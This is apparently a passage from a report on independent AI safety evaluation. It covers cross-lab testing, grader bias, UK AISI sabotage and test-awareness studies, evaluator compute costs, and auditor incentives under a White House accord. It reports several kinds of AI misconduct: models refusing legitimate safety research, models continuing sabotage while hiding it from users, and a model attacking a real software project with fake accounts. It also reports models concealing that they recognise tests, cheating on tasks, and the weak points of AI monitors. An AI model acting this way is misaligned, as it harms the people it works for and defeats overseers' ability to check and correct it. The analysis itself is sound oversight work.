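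Unfamiliar software can put another developer's model at a disadvantage. Anthropic had built its audit software for Claude and made the OpenAI models write their commands as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's tool-use system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often by announcing an action and then not taking it. Anthropic thought these problems mattered little for its findings on misuse and sycophancy but complicated its tests of deception. Neither company considered its results a precise ranking of the models.

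### Why the exchange has not become routine

Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped such tests would become regular, and iAfrica reported that both companies planned to expand them. But shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organizing.

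The companies came close to a second round of testing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep data from the tests. A strict version of that promise would prevent anyone from regrading the transcripts later.

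Accounts differ on what happened next. Mint described the negotiations in September as still in progress. A Chinese summary of The Information's report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, puts the discussions earlier in the year and adds that the deal excluded unreleased models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a podcast for the claim that the companies reached the contract stage, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Neither company appears to have published a second exchange.

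Ehsan suggests several reasons a company might back out. The tester learns where a competitor's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A rival's written warning would also help anyone who later sued the developer for releasing the model anyway. The first company to accept such tests takes on that risk while its competitors avoid it, so Ehsan thinks the practice will last only if it is compulsory. He also warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other, which would keep smaller competitors out without making models much safer.

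In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test each other's models before release, but he said his competitors had not agreed, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

The companies have instead turned to evaluators that do not sell competing models. In October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four may see things that no developer would show a rival, such as the source code, training data and unfinished versions of models listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

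Outsiders can also compare companies' models without the companies' cooperation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public comparisons itself and controls the conclusions. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan, like a rival with ordinary API access, can test only models that are already available.

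### Keeping the test and changing the judge

A developer can get part of the benefit without a contract by running its own test and having another company's model grade the results. Anthropic did this in November 2025 with a test of political even-handedness. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay favoring a Democratic health policy and one for an essay favoring a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided whether a model had helped both sides equally well.

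The Claude judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Two other developers' models thus scored higher than both Claude models, although Anthropic considers the differences among the top four too small to matter.

Anthropic then had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. This table compares their grades with Sonnet 4.5's, using figures from the announcement and from Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description:

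| Measure | Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of models' scores for even-handedness | Above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation for acknowledging opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation for refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs were even-handed. Two graders who each said "even-handed" 90% of the time at random would agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. The two judges exceeded this by 10 of a possible 18 points, which gives the kappa of about 0.55 in the table. The two Claude models agreed with each other noticeably more than Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5, as one would expect if models from one family share a standard.

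Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people, which suggests that the 85% measures how often people agreed with each other, not how often Claude's grades matched a person's. Consistency also doesn't show that the models' grades were correct.

The Claude and GPT-5 judges disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the answers in question and found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue was complex. Claude did not accept such pairs, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. So the largest disagreement came from different standards for what counts as help, not from either judge favoring its own company. The second judge was useful here mainly because its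 disagreement with the first showed staff which answers to read.

Even with a different judge, Anthropic controlled the rest of the test. It chose the topics, defined even-handedness and wrote the grading instructions that all the judges used. It also tested Claude with the Claude app's standing instructions, which included a recently added passage on political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a considerable difference. If they explain part of Claude's lead over GPT-5, even a perfect judge would still score Claude higher.

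As judges, Sonnet 4.5 gave probabilities and GPT-5 gave plain answers, so Anthropic needed a cutoff to turn the probabilities into verdicts it could compare. For opposing views, it lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 because the resulting verdicts matched GPT-5's better. This is a sensible way to align the two scales, but the judges' agreement on that measure is partly a result of the adjustment.

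### Petri as a shared tool

Anthropic released its test software, Petri, in October 2025, after using it in the exchange with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Because the software is public, anyone can choose the investigator, the target and the judge, and write new scenarios.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. Petri's third version separates the investigator and the target, so users can adjust each independently. An add-on called Dish tests a model with its real standing instructions and surrounding software, which makes it harder for the target to recognize a test.

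Anthropic no longer controls future changes to the tool, because a nonprofit now maintains it. How independent a result is still depends on who runs the tool and which models they use. A user who keeps a Claude judge and Anthropic's original scenarios will reproduce Anthropic's blind spots.

The UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic does not say which judge the institute uses or whether another judge would have given different scores. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a panel of judges from three developers, but it averaged their scores, so the results don't show whether scores differed by judge.

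An outside group could measure how much the choice of judge and investigator affects the results. It would first have several judges score the same transcripts, then keep one judge and repeat the scenarios with investigators from different developers. The second step matters because a new investigator can change the results even when the judge is still a Claude model, as in Anthropic's two experiments with o3.

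### When a mixed panel helps

A panel of judges from several developers helps catch faults that one model family tends to miss, but not faults that every model misses. How much it helps depends on the proportion of each kind, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 transcripts contain misconduct. In 20 of them, the misconduct is too subtle for any current model to detect. In another 15, it is of a kind that the target's developer has accidentally trained all its models to accept, though other developers' models can detect it. Each judge also misses, at random, 10% of the cases it could otherwise detect.

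| Judges | Cases missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One from the target's family | 42 |
| Three from the target's family, majority vote | 37 |
| One from another developer | 28 |
| One from the family and two from other developers, majority vote | 25 |
| The same three, if any one of them can raise an alarm | 20 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the related judge, and adding two more judges from the same family helps much less. Letting any one judge raise an alarm catches the most misconduct, but if each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, the three together will wrongly flag about 14%.

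No arrangement misses fewer than 20 cases. If only 5 cases were too subtle for every model, a single judge from the target's family would miss 28 and the mixed panel's majority vote would miss 10, a proportionally much larger improvement. Since leading models share many errors, a developer should not assume that few cases are too subtle for all of them.

The 2025 exchange suggests what belongs in that shared part. In the complicated scenarios about deception and self-preservation, Anthropic's judge often failed to track the consequences of the target's actions, and Anthropic did not publish those scores. A judge of similar ability from OpenAI would probably have had trouble too. Different judges can also make the same mistake by following the same badly worded instructions.

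Shared errors are also the hardest to find, because when the judges agree, nobody has a reason to look again. People who read only the transcripts the judges disagree on will miss them. They would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that every judge passed.

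## The UK AI Security Institute and the case for independent compute

A government can pay for safety tests without selling a model of its own or charging the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works this way. It is a research organization within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and studied more than 30 leading AI systems in its first two years.

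The institute earns nothing from favorable findings, but it still needs the developers' goodwill. It tests models and gives the developers its findings. It is not a regulator and cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. As of early 2026, Britain had passed no law requiring such tests, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The institute instead has partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

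The institute's partnerships with developers give it more access than a customer gets. It often receives models before release, and developers sometimes switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. In a 2025 project, it could read the full written reasoning of Claude models, though not that of GPT-5.

UK AISI publishes many of its findings itself. Others appear in the developer's own system card, as Simula notes of the institute's results for Mythos 5. Publication can come too late to inform public debate about a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, but the institute did not publish its report on the pre-release tests until December 2.

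### Would Claude sabotage safety research?

In 2026 the institute tested four Claude models to see whether they would undermine research meant to make AI safer. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. In some, the research threatens the model's own continued operation. AI graders looked for sabotage in the transcripts, and people reviewed the cases the graders flagged.

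None of the four models started sabotage on its own. If each scenario ran once, 297 results without sabotage would rule out sabotage rates above about 1%, but only for scenarios like these.

A second experiment placed the model partway through an act of sabotage. Another AI model wrote realistic records of an agent undermining its task, and the researchers cut these off at various points. The Claude model then continued each record as if the earlier reasoning and actions were its own. It could correct the damage or carry on with the sabotage.

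| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also much more likely than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage and the earlier record included reasoning about it, its output to the user contradicted its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for the other two models. The institute does not know what caused the difference.

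A model in real use would rarely take over a half-finished act of sabotage, so this experiment is weaker evidence about real use than the first. It could happen, though, in a company where several models take turns on one task. It is not known whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

### When the model suspects a test

All four models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

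A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is. In the institute's 2025 tests, models often mentioned that they might be in a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and if Mythos 5.2 always did so, the 96% would not matter.

A large test can provide much less evidence than its size suggests if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and finds no misconduct. Taken at face value, this rules out misconduct rates above about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them and behaved better for that reason, only the other 40 provide evidence about its behavior in real use, and 40 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7%.

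Even those 40 may not be safe to count, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's results for Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model's predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the institute ran 122 simulated attacks on company networks with seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It deliberately gave the models internet access. In 10 runs, a model took actions on the real internet that the institute had not approved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos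 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to vouch for it. The project's developer rejected the code.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 often justified its actions in its reasoning by treating real targets as simulated. It often continued even when the investigators told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the session from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

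The institute then put a range of models into similar situations, including a fully simulated one. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that if a model correctly says its simulated surroundings are fake and then misbehaves, it is hard to know whether it would do the same in real use. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

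When a model can recognize that it is being tested, an independent tester has no advantage over the developer and may be worse off. Anthropic can suppress a model's internal representations of being tested, as it did with Opus 4.7, but a tester that can only send messages to the model has no way to do this. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside testers, including governments, need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal activity.

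Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute built an imitation of Claude Code by studying the messages that the real program sends. On everyday tasks, the model best at telling the imitation from real use was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models still recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. If equally high stakes in real work made a model just as suspicious, its behavior in the test would still be representative of its behavior in that work.

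### Claude as the institute's investigator

In that 2025 project, the institute itself used a Claude model to test Claude. The investigator in every session was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed best in early trials. It questioned Opus 4.1, an early version of Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 itself, and GPT-5. The institute ran the tests with an adapted version of Anthropic's Petri.

Using this investigator brought back part of the problem that an outside tester should solve, because Claude models may share blind spots. The target also had to play an assistant inside Anthropic, a setting that suited Claude better than GPT-5.

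The other possible source of bias is the AI grader, which flagged a small share of transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read some of the flagged transcripts and decided that all of those were false alarms. Reading only flagged transcripts could not reveal sabotage that the grader had missed. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. The institute's summary of the 2026 tests mentions AI graders but does not name them.

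In a separate study of cheating, the institute took more care over missed cases. It tested its AI monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many the monitor would miss, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums. The artificial sabotage records from 2026 could serve the same purpose for the sabotage judge, since the researchers know they contain sabotage.

Dependence on Claude also caused a more practical problem, because Claude sometimes refused to help with the research. Sonnet 4.5 would not help a researcher format the scenario descriptions for the 2025 project because the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would think they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after reading a written justification, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. Souly and colleagues call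 such refusals rare, but a developer that trains its model to decline certain work also affects what testers can do with it.

### Running one's own judge

One remedy is independent compute, computing capacity that the evaluator controls and the developer neither supplies nor monitors. At its most modest, this means the evaluator runs its own investigator and judge. UK AISI could do this by downloading an open-weight model from another developer and running it on government computers.

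The choice of model and the choice of computer solve different problems. A tester that pays OpenAI for a GPT judge avoids the risk of Claude favoring Claude, but OpenAI can see the transcripts and may retire or update the judge between rounds of tests. A tester that runs the judge on its own computer can keep it unchanged for as long as it wants and keep the judge's reasoning private. A later government could use that judge to grade a new model by the same standard.

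An open-weight judge would probably miss more than the best commercial models, but its mistakes might overlap less with theirs, as Hossain and colleagues found for small open-weight models.

The target's developer would still see half of every conversation, because the target runs on the developer's servers and receives the scenario there.

### Hosting the target's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If UK AISI ran the target on its own computers, Anthropic could not observe the tests. This matters even if nobody intends to cheat, because test scenarios left in a developer's logs could end up in training data. The next model would then do well on those scenarios without having improved in general.

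Hosting the weights also prevents the developer from changing the model during the test. The developer might otherwise add a filter, alter the hidden instructions or move the tester to a newer version, all for ordinary reasons. A tester with the weights knows that every run used the same model, can repeat a strange result months later, and can examine the model's internal activity without asking permission.

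The institute would still need to know that the company released the same model the institute tested. The two can differ, as METR's early version of Mythos 5.2 differed from the final one. If the model is public, the institute can check this cheaply by buying ordinary access and repeating part of the test.

The difficulty is security, because someone who steals the weights of Mythos 5.2 can run it without any safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Each additional site that holds the weights gives thieves another target. Keeping them at a testing institute also adds risk, because the institute deliberately runs models that try to break into computers. During one faulty test that was impossible to solve, a model tried to get into UK AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In the July incident,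 the institute ended the runs within about an hour of an alert, but by then Mythos 5 had contacted real people.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after that incident. By October 1 it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute could then resume most of its testing but still had work to do. A developer could reasonably want that work finished before handing over its most valuable file.

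As a compromise, the developer could keep the weights on its own computers and let the tester examine the model's internal activity there. This would avoid a second copy of the weights and help address the model's awareness of being tested, but the developer could still watch the tests.

### Paying for enough runs

An evaluator also needs to pay for its runs. If the developer instead provides free use of the model, the developer decides how large the test can be.

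Suppose an outside group wants to repeat Anthropic's audit of about 4,100 sessions. Assume each session has 20 turns and produces a transcript of 50,000 tokens. The investigator writes 30,000 of these, including the simulated files, and the target writes 20,000. The investigator and the target each read the whole conversation so far at every turn, for a total of about 500,000 tokens per model per session. The judge reads the finished transcript once and writes 5,000 tokens. Assume also that all three models cost as much as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for which Help Net Security gives standard prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

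| Model | Tokens read per session | Tokens written per session | Cost per session | Cost of 4,100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 500,000 | 20,000 | $4.80 | $19,680 |
| Investigator | 500,000 | 30,000 | $5.20 | $21,320 |
| Judge | 50,000 | 5,000 | $0.60 | $2,460 |
| Total | 1,050,000 | 55,000 | $10.60 | $43,460 |

A government can easily afford $43,460. Adding two judges from other developers would cost about $5,000 more at the same prices, so a mixed panel is one of the cheapest improvements available. Staff to design scenarios and read transcripts would cost far more.

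In a session of 200 turns instead of 20, each model writes ten times as much but reads a hundred times as much, because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. A session then costs about $824 and the whole audit about $3.4 million. Discounts for repeated text could reduce this considerably, but a tester on a small budget will still be tempted to leave out very long tasks, which Anthropic already lists as a blind spot of its own audit.

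Rare behavior is also expensive to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 3,000 sessions, a tester needs to run about 9,000 sessions, which would cost $95,000 at the lower price. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the cost rises to about $3.2 million.

UK AISI's hacking tests show how much a tester's token budget can affect the results. In its simulated takeover of a company network, Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A tester with a lower limit would have found the model less dangerous. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. Narrowing that range to about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate would take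 about 80 attempts, which would cost at least $64,000 before discounts at $8 per million tokens.

### Public computers and American models

Public testers have some computing capacity of their own. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it promised priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that now has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. An open-weight judge needs only a few of them. However, priority access doesn't guarantee a fixed share, and hosting a developer's secret weights on the machine would raise all the security problems above.

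Testers can also save resources by sharing work. UK AISI has published parts of its testing software, and in May and June 2026 it announced collaborations with Australia's AI Safety Institute and with Germany. Shared software saves each country from building its own, but if they all use the same scenarios and the same judge, they will also make the same mistakes.

More compute would not have helped the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, because Anthropic declined to give it access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern within the British government. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had received access.

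Later in September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In the report, a senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because the companies are American.

The institute's closest US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center has the advantage of being in the same government as the officials who decide who tests first. That may also make it harder for the center to publish a result that embarrasses a company the government wants to promote. UK AISI is further from that pressure, but an American decision can cut off its access. In June 2026, for example, US export controls forced Anthropic to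 suspend access to Mythos 5 until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

The institute has not lost access altogether. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and in the fall Anthropic gave it Mythos 5.2.

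## The White House Accord: auditors hired by the companies they audit

The US government has left most outside checking of AI developers to auditors the developers hire. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

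### Four layers and two deadlines

The text is only about a page long. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
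2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

On December 3, the White House announced dates for these steps (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

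The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The standards will also be internal. Suppose a company intends its monitor to check 10% of what its AI agents do, roughly the share Anthropic once checked in its internal tests of Opus 4.6. An auditor who confirms that it does has found the monitor "operating as intended", even though METR recommended checking nearly everything.

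### The auditors named so far

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have named outside evaluators in connection with the accord. The table combines details from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and ITPro.

| Company | Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, by six people with access like an employee's |
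| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review of the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Tests of models and safeguards, with many details still open |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
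| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Most of these assignments cover only part of the third layer. Goodfire helps OpenAI debug its models, which is closer to research support than to an audit. Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to blind spots, because Transluce looks for problems that OpenAI's own tests would miss.

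### One model in every layer

Nothing in the accord stops a developer's own AI from doing the work of all four layers.

The developer's own AI already does much of the first-layer monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a ban on AI monitors would probably reduce monitoring.

The internal team has the same problem. To learn what a monitor misses, the team has to look at activity the monitor let through, and the quickest way is to have a model reread some of it. If the monitor runs on that same model with similar instructions, the team mostly learns how consistent the monitor's judgments are. The team would learn more by planting known violations in the logs.

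External auditors also depend on AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine is quoting the investigators' own account of their limits. When confidential records can't leave a developer's offices, the developer's own model may also be the easiest to analyze them with.

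An auditor can depend on the company's AI even if it doesn't run that AI itself. One claim Apollo Research will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI will give Apollo the behavior that its monitoring has flagged. This won't include anything the monitoring missed, but Apollo can look for that because it will also get access to the monitoring systems and the computing power for its own tests.

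Directors on the board committee will read reports, not transcripts. By then, the same model may have flagged the incidents, rechecked the flags, searched the logs for the auditor and drafted the summaries. The directors could easily mistake three reports that agree for three separate checks.

Suppose agents commit 100 violations and each of the first three layers, working alone, would miss 20. If the misses are unrelated, 20 violations get past the first layer, 4 past the second and about 1 past the third. Now suppose all three layers use the same model, which never recognizes 10 of the violations and misses another 10 at random in each layer. Then 20 get past the first layer, 11 past the second and 10 past the third, so the auditor adds almost nothing.

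An auditor could avoid most of this at little cost. Having another developer's model regrade every session would cost about $2,500, by the earlier estimate for Anthropic's behavioral audit. A person could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the company's judge had passed. But the accord doesn't require auditors to rerun or recheck evidence produced by AI.

### Who qualifies, who pays and who may publish

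The accord also sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish audit results, as The National Law Review points out. The government has no role in choosing or approving auditors. For now, the companies are settling these questions themselves in contracts.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR charges nothing for its risk assessments, so it meets the requirement of financial independence fairly well.

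Accenture is a harder case. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that damaged confidence in leading models could hurt its main business.

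The auditor's access depends on the company. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly dispute. Those in the third also get access like an employee's. So far only METR has this, and even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

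Apollo will have six people on site at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI may also redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

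Mowshowitz approves of the four evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

The terms for what evaluators can publish seem to have improved under pressure. In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. On October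 15, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. But a long delay could also keep a bad result unpublished until after a release.

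Auditors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In the fall, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, such fear would make interviews less useful to an auditor.

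### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. The best test of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where highly polluting plants had to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They describe the two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants, about half of which, chosen at random, moved to the new system:

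- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Separate teams returned to some of the plants without warning and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system, and the experimenters also measured their pollution independently. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the readings were accurate.

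Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest people.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but clear improvement. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

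### How far the result carries over to AI

The accord leaves developers in much the same position as plants under Gujarat's old system. Developers can choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to renew the contract. They also have their own limits, and an audit result can fall just below them.

Auditors of AI companies may have more to lose from slanting a report than the auditors in Gujarat did. METR and Apollo Research depend on their reputations with other researchers, who read their work closely, while few people outside the regulator would have read a Gujarati plant's audit. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. The false reports in Gujarat are therefore a reason to worry about the incentive, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI auditors will give in to it.

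Random assignment would also be difficult with only six companies and few qualified evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that specializes in biological weapons can't easily replace one that studies models' internal activity. A pool could still assign auditors at random within each specialty, or companies could at least give up the power to dismiss an auditor after a bad report.

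Central payment would be easier to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund according to their size, and someone other than the client could set the fees. This would remove much of the financial pressure on auditors, but it wouldn't reduce correlated error, because an auditor paid by the fund could still use Claude to evaluate Claude.

The repeated measurements are the most useful part of the Gujarat experiment for AI, because they can expose both dishonesty and mistakes. But a second team in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and get a number that both sides had to accept. Rechecking works almost as well for some AI evidence, such as whether a model escaped from an isolated computer. It works less well for judging whether a vague answer was honest, and no instrument can measure whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

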